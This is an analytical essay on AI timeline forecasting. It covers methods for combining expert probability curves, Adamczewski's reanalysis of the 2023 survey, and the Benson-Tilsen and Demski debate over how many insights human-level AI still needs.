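The two curves stay within about two percentage points of each other between 0.2 and 0.8, but the straight lines give a 2.5% chance that at most 5% of the research is done, compared with 0.6% for the beta curve. In the invented field, with 200 insights found and 4 more each year, having at most 5% done means waiting 950 years or more. A's average wait is therefore infinite with the straight lines and about 97 years with the beta curve. The analyst can't tell from A's answers which curve is right, but could show her both and let her choose.

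A beta curve also can't include a lump of probability at X = 1. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that nothing is missing, the analyst should set that 10% aside and fit the curve to the rest.

### Averaging up and averaging across

Another invented forecaster, E, is more optimistic than A. Her 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. No beta curve passes through all three. One with a = 7 and b = 2 nearly matches the lower two, but it gives a 6% chance that X is above 0.95, while she gave 10%. Straight lines between the quantiles match all three, so the figures below use them for both forecasters.

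*Averaging probabilities* means choosing a value of X and averaging the heights of the curves there. *Averaging quantiles* means choosing a probability and averaging the values of X at which the curves reach it. If there are k forecasters, with curves F₁ to F_k and quantiles Q₁ to Q_k, the two averages are

$$\bar F(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar Q(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q_i(p)$$

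On a graph, the first formula combines the curves vertically and the second combines them horizontally. Both give every forecaster equal weight, but an analyst could instead weight forecasters by their performance on test questions.

| | 10% quantile of X | Median | 90% quantile | Waits at those three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 200, 50 and 12.5 years |
| E | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 33, 12.5 and 2.6 years |
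| Averaging probabilities | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 155, 24 and 4 years |
| Averaging quantiles | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 75, 27 and 7 years |

A's and E's medians are close, but their 10% quantiles correspond to waits that differ by 80 years. Averaging their quantiles gives a range from 0.40 to 0.88, which is the average width of their two ranges. Averaging their probabilities gives a wider range than either forecaster's, because it counts their disagreement as further uncertainty.

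### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Analysts face the same choices when survey respondents forecast dates. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a two-parameter family for quantities with no upper limit, to each person's three answers and then averaged the probabilities. They did the same with the 2023 answers. In December 2024, Tom Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 data for AI Impacts that tested how much these choices matter.

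He found that the gamma curve often fits badly. Like the beta curve that can't match E, it has only two parameters, so it can match any two answers but not always a third. When it fails, it tends to match two answers closely and miss the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

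He blames the use of squared differences, which treat a five-point miss at 99% as no worse than a five-point miss at 50%. He prefers the log loss,

$$L = -\sum_{i}\left[p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\right]$$

where p_i is the stated probability and p̂_i the fitted one. This penalises misses near 0 and 1 much more heavily. He also tried the Weibull and generalised gamma families, along with "flexible" curves of his own design that pass through all three answers.

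None of this made much difference to the combined dates. More than 15% of the squared-difference fits were extremely poor, yet replacing them hardly changed the combined curve. He suggests that the many acceptable fits outweighed the bad ones, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. The family of curves may not matter much for a survey with hundreds of respondents, but it matters more when combining two or three people's views of X, because there are few other curves to outweigh a bad one.

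The method of combining forecasts had a large effect. Averaging the years was useless because a few people gave enormous numbers. The median answer for the time until a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski also considered the *geometric mean of odds*, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. The ordinary average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and that of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, so a tenfold difference in one forecast barely changes the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and 1.0% for the same pairs. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero no matter how many people disagree, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Trimming the extremes first avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on where the analyst trims.

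That left him with the mean of the probabilities and their median, which is the curves' middle value in each year. He chose the median. He also pooled the answers about all tasks with those about all occupations, giving the two questions equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
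| All occupations: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues' paper gives 2116 for the 50% chance on occupations.)

The most quoted date, 2047, becomes 2073 in the new analysis, almost entirely because the analysis includes the answers about occupations. Hardly any of the change comes from the curves or the median. When Adamczewski analysed each question separately, his 50% dates were very similar to the old ones. The forum post *experts ai timelines are longer than you have been told* uses his analysis to support the claim in its title. That argument has some merit, since the answers about occupations get much less attention, but it would be wrong to attribute the later date to better statistics.

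The median puts the 80% date at 2103, whereas averaging the probabilities from both questions would put it somewhere between 2110 and 2843. The mean rises slowly because sceptics pull it down. If a quarter of respondents give almost no chance before 2500, the mean can't go much above 75% until then, however certain everyone else is. The median passes 80% once more than half the respondents give a probability above 80%, however low the sceptics' answers are.

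Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He is much more confident about the flexible curves, which barely affect the dates.

### Which average to use

Averaging quantiles is best justified when forecasters are estimating the same thing and differ mainly through error. If one forecaster's curve is slightly too far left and another's slightly too far right, averaging their quantiles gives a curve that is roughly in the right place and no wider than a typical forecaster's. Averaging their probabilities would give a wider range than the individual forecasters had, even though pooling their judgement should make the group more certain.

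Suppose instead that one forecaster is sure X is between 0.1 and 0.2, and another is sure it is between 0.8 and 0.9. Averaging quantiles puts all the probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which both forecasters rule out. In the invented field, that means a wait of 41 to 61 years, although the first forecaster expects at least 200 years and the second at most 12.5. Averaging probabilities gives each forecaster's range a 50% chance, which is much closer to what a listener should believe if she can't tell who is right.

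Another drawback of averaging quantiles is that the result depends on the scale. Averaging A's and E's 10% quantiles of X gives 0.40, which corresponds to a wait of 75 years. Averaging the corresponding waits, 200 and 33 years, gives 117 years. Averaging probabilities gives 155 years on either scale, because the chance that X is at most 0.24 is the same as the chance that the wait is at least 155 years.

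The median of the curves also doesn't depend on the scale, and it is the same whether the analyst takes it vertically or horizontally. Adamczewski relies on this without proving it. It holds for an odd number of steadily rising curves because a majority of them have reached a height p by a given year exactly when a majority have their p-quantile in or before that year.

The median's weakness is that it can fail to reflect the views of nearly half the group. If six of eleven forecasters are sure that X is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the other five are sure that it is between 0.8 and 0.9, the median curve lies entirely in the lower range. If one of the six then switches to the higher range, the whole median curve moves there too, and the wait falls from centuries to about a decade. In an average of the probabilities, the same switch would move only one-eleventh of the probability to the higher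 range.

Cooke and colleagues got smaller errors from combining experts' full distributions than from averaging their medians. This is some evidence for averaging probabilities rather than quantiles, since a median is the 50% quantile. But many quantities that experts estimate have no natural upper limit, so one extreme answer can ruin an average of medians. X can't go above 1, so averaging probabilities would probably have a smaller advantage for X.

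Averaging probabilities seems a better default for X than averaging quantiles. People disagree enormously about how much research is missing, and averaging quantiles shortens the low tail, which covers the cases where human-level AI is a long way off. A group whose curves overlap closely can use either method.

### When forecasters count different things

Any method of averaging can mislead if forecasters mean different things by X. Suppose A counts 200 insights found since 1956 and thinks 200 more are missing. E counts those 200 found insights plus 600 pieces of older mathematics, and agrees with A about which 200 are missing. A's best guess is then 50% and E's is 80%. Yet if both expect 4 new insights a year, they agree that the remaining research will take 50 years.

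An analyst who doesn't know this will average their curves and use A's count of 200 for both. The combined median wait is then 24 or 27 years, depending on the method, which is about half what either of them believes. Converting each person's curve into dates using her own count and pace before combining them avoids this error.

Two forecasters can also appear to agree when they don't, for example if both answer 50% but one is counting ideas and the other is counting tasks.

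### When to publish the separate curves

A small group should usually publish everyone's curve, since a dozen lines fit on one graph. It should leave out the combined curve if the curves fall into separate clusters, or if its members are counting different things and the analyst can't convert their answers to a common measure. Calculating both averages is a useful check. If they lead to clearly different waits, as they do for A and E, the members disagree too much for one curve to represent them.

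Clusters do occur in practice. In the 2023 survey, many respondents put the probability that all occupations would be automated by 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%. An average near the middle describes hardly any of them. On a narrower question, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematics problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave it only a 30% chance.

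A graph of a thousand respondents' curves would be unreadable, so Adamczewski shades the middle half of the curves. For 2048, that band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance. A band containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the whole graph. Readers can easily confuse such a band with the much narrower confidence interval around the average. Grace and colleagues warn that their interval shrank in 2023 because they had more respondents, not because respondents had come to agree.

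The Forecasting Research Institute reports a separate median for each type of forecaster. The median forecast for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Reporting separate medians requires no fitted curves and shows the disagreement between groups, but hides disagreement within each group.

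The main argument against publishing only separate results is that readers will pick one anyway. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. If an organiser needs a headline, he recommends giving two points, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, so that readers at least see a range.

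## Arguments that few or many insights remain

Combining people's curves doesn't show whose curve is right. People who put X near 90% usually think researchers can reach human-level AI by improving today's methods, perhaps with one or two new ideas, while those who put it near 10% usually think language models lack something basic to intelligence that nobody yet understands.

### The case that little is missing

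One argument that few insights remain is that AI has improved steadily as developers made systems larger and refined existing methods. Abram Demski gives a rough version of it in Benson-Tilsen and Demski's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between two people who have worked on AI safety. He judged that GPT-1 (2018) wrote like an elementary-school pupil, GPT-3 (2020) like a high-school student, GPT-4 (2023) like an undergraduate and Claude 3 Opus (2024) like a graduate student. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level.

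AI models have also improved quickly on difficult tests. GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 at on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored well on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test of the same ability.

The last premise is that the remaining gaps look like engineering problems. Khoja and Hiscott think this of almost every gap except long-term memory storage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, must think something similar. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. That forecast can be right only if companies can find any missing insights within a few years.

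None of these premises gives a value for X by itself. Steady progress could come from a steady supply of new insights, and the curve would then look equally smooth whether two insights remained or a thousand. The third premise matters most, and it depends on whether people can recognise an engineering problem before anyone has solved it.

### The case that much is missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski's opponent in the debate, set out the opposite view in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He uses "AGI" to mean a system that affects the world as humanity has, by working out how to work things out and using the results to build powerful technology. He expects the first AGI to combine a set of ideas about intelligence as significant as gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks) or universal computation. In his view, a few deep, original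 thinkers find most such ideas, and one idea often has to come before the next, so hiring more researchers speeds up progress only a little.

He claims, "though not super strongly", that researchers don't yet have enough of these ideas. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that; his median was around 2075. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires.

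Much of his essay explains why he rejects the reasons people give for thinking AGI is close. One is that the old obstacles have gone and nobody can see a new one. He replies that bridges don't hold weight just because nothing prevents them from doing so; somebody has to know how to build one. People who have built many similar things can reasonably expect a new design to work if they see no problem with it, but nobody has built an AGI.

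Another argument is that researchers "just need" one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a system improves by competing against copies of itself. Benson-Tilsen thinks people who say this confuse the first useful example of an idea with its most powerful form. AlphaZero learned to play board games through self-play, but children learn through a much richer kind, and building AlphaZero doesn't mean that researchers understand how children do it. A forecaster who counts "continual learning" as a single missing insight may be making the same mistake.

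People also cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular task. Some conclude that only computing power matters. But as Benson-Tilsen points out, researchers still have to invent the general methods, so the lesson is about which insights are worth having.

Benson-Tilsen argues that the impressive performance of language models should have led people to conclude both that the models were more general than expected and that holding a conversation takes less general intelligence than they had thought. He thinks people drew only the first conclusion. A person who talks sensibly about an area of mathematics can usually adapt its concepts to a new problem, but sensible talk from a language model is not reliable evidence that it can do the same. Benson-Tilsen thinks the best signs of real understanding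 lie in long tasks that are hard to score, but developers train and test models mostly on short tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, also thinks language models won't reach human level, but he is more specific about what they lack. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed systems that learn a model of how the world works, largely by watching it, and use that model to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. Someone who agrees with LeCun about language models could still give a fairly high X if she thinks his design is nearly right and researchers already have most of its parts.

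Such doubts were common in a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. That is strong evidence that most of these researchers thought X was below 100%, but weak evidence of how far below. Respondents could answer "very unlikely" whether they thought one insight was missing or a thousand. Demski could also give that answer, since in the debate he gave at most a 10% chance of superintelligence by mid-2030 if nothing changed except the size of training runs. His overall chance was several times higher because he expected new methods as well.

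### Benson-Tilsen and Demski

At the start of the debate, Demski gave a 50–60% probability that superintelligence, a system that can do almost anything better than people, would exist by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then. In the comments, he gave his own probability as 0.5–1%.

He answered Demski's school-grades argument by saying that language models learn from text that people wrote, so it wouldn't be a coincidence if they stopped improving near human level. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as stated. Demski's better argument is that companies have changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. Training on human text limits a model to roughly what people can write. In 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good.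 Reasoning models, which are trained on problems whose answers software can check, followed in 2024. Demski thinks their limit is whatever anyone can test, which is well above human level.

Benson-Tilsen compares the recent rise in AI ability to water rising behind a dam because someone has fully opened another dam upstream. The upstream water is the stock of human writing, which companies can absorb only once. There may be other closed dams further up, but nobody knows how many or when they will open. If the analogy holds, the recent trend is poor evidence of what comes next. Demski replied that most of the water from the opened dam had yet to arrive, and that it might burst a second dam by letting AI collect and apply everything researchers have already published.

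They also disagreed about creativity. Benson-Tilsen says that children largely work out for themselves what a chair is and learn the word afterwards, whereas language models copy the concept from people. Demski thinks models are slightly creative already. He cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the code for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model merely attached a name to a concept it already had. Demski worries that people will keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet, and that's a fair worry, but Benson-Tilsen did list some things he expected language models not to do in the next few years:

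- come up with many new mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own
- do insightful science without human help
- match the performance of 2025 models after training on 300 times less data (he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times)

The first is easy to misread because an AI system that proved hard theorems with existing concepts would be impressive but wouldn't show that he was wrong.

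Mateusz Bagiński compared fixing the faults of language models one at a time to whack-a-mole. Demski said that this was a good strategy for making AI more capable, because a researcher who fails can always try again. Bagiński replied that unlimited attempts might guarantee success eventually, but that Demski was forecasting success by 2030. If all the faults have one underlying cause, researchers could spend those years fixing individual faults without addressing it.

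Demski's strongest reply to the claim that deep ideas are missing is that AI could help people find them, so it may not need to supply them itself. Some designs for AI have taken a professor and several generations of students thirty years to implement. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could test all the untried ideas in the literature and come up with better ones sooner. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up the research that matters, but doubts that it will more than double the pace. He says that most researchers never have an idea of the necessary kind, and that giving them ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas.

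By the end, Demski had lowered his own estimate to about 30%. He had noticed that companies make a major change in training methods only about once every two years, so he expected people to produce just one or two more before AI started to contribute much to research. His forecast therefore depends on whether one or two changes would be enough.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that number. Suppose that major changes arrive at random, one every two years on average:

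| Changes still needed | Chance of getting them all within five years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | under 0.1% |

Demski's 30% would make sense for someone who thinks three or four changes are needed, or who is unsure whether the number is two or ten. Benson-Tilsen's 1% would make sense for someone who is fairly sure more than five are needed, or who thinks changes of this kind don't count towards the total. The two forecasters could agree on everything that has happened in AI so far and still differ this much.

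Benson-Tilsen argues that people who don't know how many ideas are missing should spread their probability widely, which he says implies a long wait. Spreading it widely is reasonable, but whether that implies a long wait depends on whether one spreads it over X or over orders of magnitude. In the invented field, that choice can be the difference between decades and centuries. Demski also objected that one can infer little from the absence of a bridge about how long it will take to build one once people are trying. Benson-Tilsen replied that anyone who predicts "a few years" should at least have seen a working demonstration of the main parts.

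### Can anyone tell that two insights are missing?

Demski's forecast has an odd feature. His chance of superintelligence in any one year is high until about 2030 and then falls steeply. To discuss this, forecasters use the *hazard rate*, the chance that something happens in the next period given that it hasn't happened yet:

$$h_t = P(\text{arrival in year } t \mid \text{no arrival before year } t)$$

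A 60% chance over five years means a constant hazard rate of about 17% a year. At that rate the chance of arrival would reach 84% after ten years, but Demski doesn't expect the rate to stay constant. The computing power in the largest training systems has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and he thinks this can't continue much beyond 2030 because of the cost. He would also take five more years without superintelligence as evidence that deep learning was the wrong approach.

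Benson-Tilsen sees no reason for such a sharp drop, which would imply that AI needs either slightly more computing power than it has today or several more decades of research, with little chance of anything in between. New resources take time to reach the right projects, and a new insight takes time to apply and may lead to smaller insights. These delays should spread the hazard rate out.

Demski's second reason would make the hazard rate fall gradually. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that deep learning is nearly sufficient. The hazard rate is 20% a year if it is and 1% if it isn't, so her overall rate starts at 10.5%. Each year without success makes it less likely that deep learning is nearly sufficient, and her rate falls to 5.9% after five years and 3% after ten. A sudden drop would have to come from Demski's first reason, but even if investment stopped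 growing in 2030, researchers would still be learning to use the machines they had bought in 2029.

A commenter on the debate defended a forecast with two peaks, one before 2030 and one much later. He thought it reasonable to ask how likely it is that he is "merely two insights from AGI, as opposed to one or many". Benson-Tilsen replied that he had no idea how anyone could judge that.

The calculation behind the table shows how that judgement affects a forecast. Benson-Tilsen's essay suggests modelling the wait as a mixture of Erlang distributions, each of which describes how long it takes for a given number of random events, here insights, to occur. Suppose that important insights arrive once every two years on average. If a forecaster thinks that either 2 or 20 are missing, with equal probability, her forecast has two distinct peaks. She gives a 48% chance of success in the first ten years,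 2% in the next ten, and 49% in the forty after that. If she instead thinks every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely, her forecast is nearly flat, at about 2.5% for each of the next 25 years or so. Her hazard rate then climbs slowly, from 2.5% now to about 5% after twenty years.

The humps therefore come entirely from ruling out the numbers in the middle. The forecaster needs a reason to think the answer could be 2 or 20 but not 7. Benson-Tilsen accepts that such reasons could exist. For example, someone might have a design in mind with two parts missing, and believe that nothing similar will work if it fails. He says many people have told him they have a design like this, but none could explain it when he asked.

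The commenter's example was software that can now build three-dimensional scenes from flat images. He compared this to the human ability to imagine situations, which he thinks is one of the last pieces needed. Benson-Tilsen thought that this ability in people was a product of something more general, which would be missed by building the ability in separately. Forecaster D, who thinks the field is either nearly finished or barely under way, should also expect to be challenged. Her curve is coherent, but an elicitor should ask her what rules out intermediate amounts of progress, and flatten the dip in the middle of the curve if she has no answer.

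### Multiplying the steps

Another way to argue that human-level AI is far off is to list everything it requires and multiply the probabilities of meeting each requirement. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this to estimate the chance that by 2043 we will have transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work cheaply and at scale. Each probability assumes that the earlier requirements have been met.

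| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn tasks quickly enough | 40% |
| Running them costs no more than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies can build good, cheap robots | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
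| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Only the first step is mainly about missing insights, and they thought it would probably succeed, so their 0.4% is a poor argument for a low X. Someone could still use the same method to argue for a low X by listing the missing insights and estimating the probability that each is found in time.

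Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". With enough stages, almost anything looks unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 11%, and an honest forecaster who feels unsure about a step will rarely go much above 80%. The multiplication itself is correct, however. For three steps,

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

and the same pattern holds for any number. The errors come from the probabilities people put in and the steps they treat as necessary.

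People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps in a sequence have succeeded, so they can fail to raise their estimates for the later ones. In an example with invented numbers, five insights are missing and each has a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. Multiplying the five chances together gives 8%, but that treats the insights as independent. They probably share a cause, such as how productive AI research turns out to be. If a productive period and an unproductive one are equally likely, and each insight has a 90% chance in the first and a 30% chance in the second, each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of getting all five is 30%. Once the first insight has arrived, a productive period looks more likely, so the chance of the second rises to 75%. After four have arrived, the chance of the fifth is 89%.

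Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did allow for this, and that their probability of expanding chip production would have been much lower without it. A critic pointed out that their 30% chance of a war preventing AGI seemed to assume that chip production was still concentrated in Taiwan, even though companies would be massively expanding it by that stage in the list. Sanders agreed that the figure might be too high for that reason.

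The list also leaves out the ways that success at one step could make up for failure at another. Much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and AI that is bad at physical work could still automate the research needed to get better at it. The same critic added three favourable surprises, such as the opposite of a depression, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on course for transformative AGI. That alone raised the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. The 5% is arbitrary, as such numbers generally are, but even 1% each would give about 3%.

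The same trick can be used in reverse against a pessimist. For human-level AI *not* to arrive by 2043, every route to it has to fail. Assigning each of ten routes an 80% chance of failing and multiplying gives only an 11% chance that AI doesn't arrive by then.

The method still has uses. Businesses use it successfully to predict how many website visitors will buy something, since they can measure how many drop out at each stage. People also often make the opposite mistake and find a long, detailed story convincing without multiplying the probabilities of its steps. For X, a list of steps is a good way to find out what a forecaster thinks is missing, but the product of their probabilities deserves little trust unless she has also considered how the steps depend on one another and what could make some unnecessary.

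### How precise should a curve be?

Ord thinks arguing over whether human-level AI is near or far is mostly the wrong debate. He forecasts when we will have transformative AI, loosely defined as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If the date depended only on insights, his forecast would correspond to a median X of 81% in the invented field, with a range from 33% to 94%.

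Ord gives two reasons for such a broad curve. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and a forecaster with a narrow curve has to believe that nearly all of those who disagree with her are wrong. The second is that many well-informed people have broad curves too. One example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who has a reputation for expecting AI very soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval extends past 2050. Ord says that if Kokotajlo summarized this forecast as "four years", almost everyone would take him to mean three to five.

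The breadth of the forecast matters for planning. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving before then. A book is therefore still worth writing, though someone who considered only the early arrival dates might not start one. He also recommends that governments prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least ready then.

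Some critics of AI forecasting think that even a broad curve can claim too much, because it still gives an exact probability for every year. One of them advises forecasters not to choose between two numbers when they have no reason to prefer either. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether her median for X is 40% or 50%, which in the invented field would mean waits of 75 and 50 years. On this advice, she should report both curves and everything between them instead of settling on 45%. She can still reject values that her knowledge rules out.

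A defender of detailed forecasting models replied that nobody claims to know the inputs precisely, and that writing down numbers shows the reasoning behind a belief more clearly than words do. The critic answered that a range is also made of numbers. That seems right for reporting a belief, but a range isn't always enough to make a decision. Suppose a five-year project is worth starting only if the chance that human-level AI arrives before it ends is below 40%. Someone whose range is 10–30% can go ahead without narrowing it. If the limit is 20%, she can't decide from the range alone, and has to choose a single probability or adopt some other rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome. An elicitor can record the range and leave that choice to the person making the decision.
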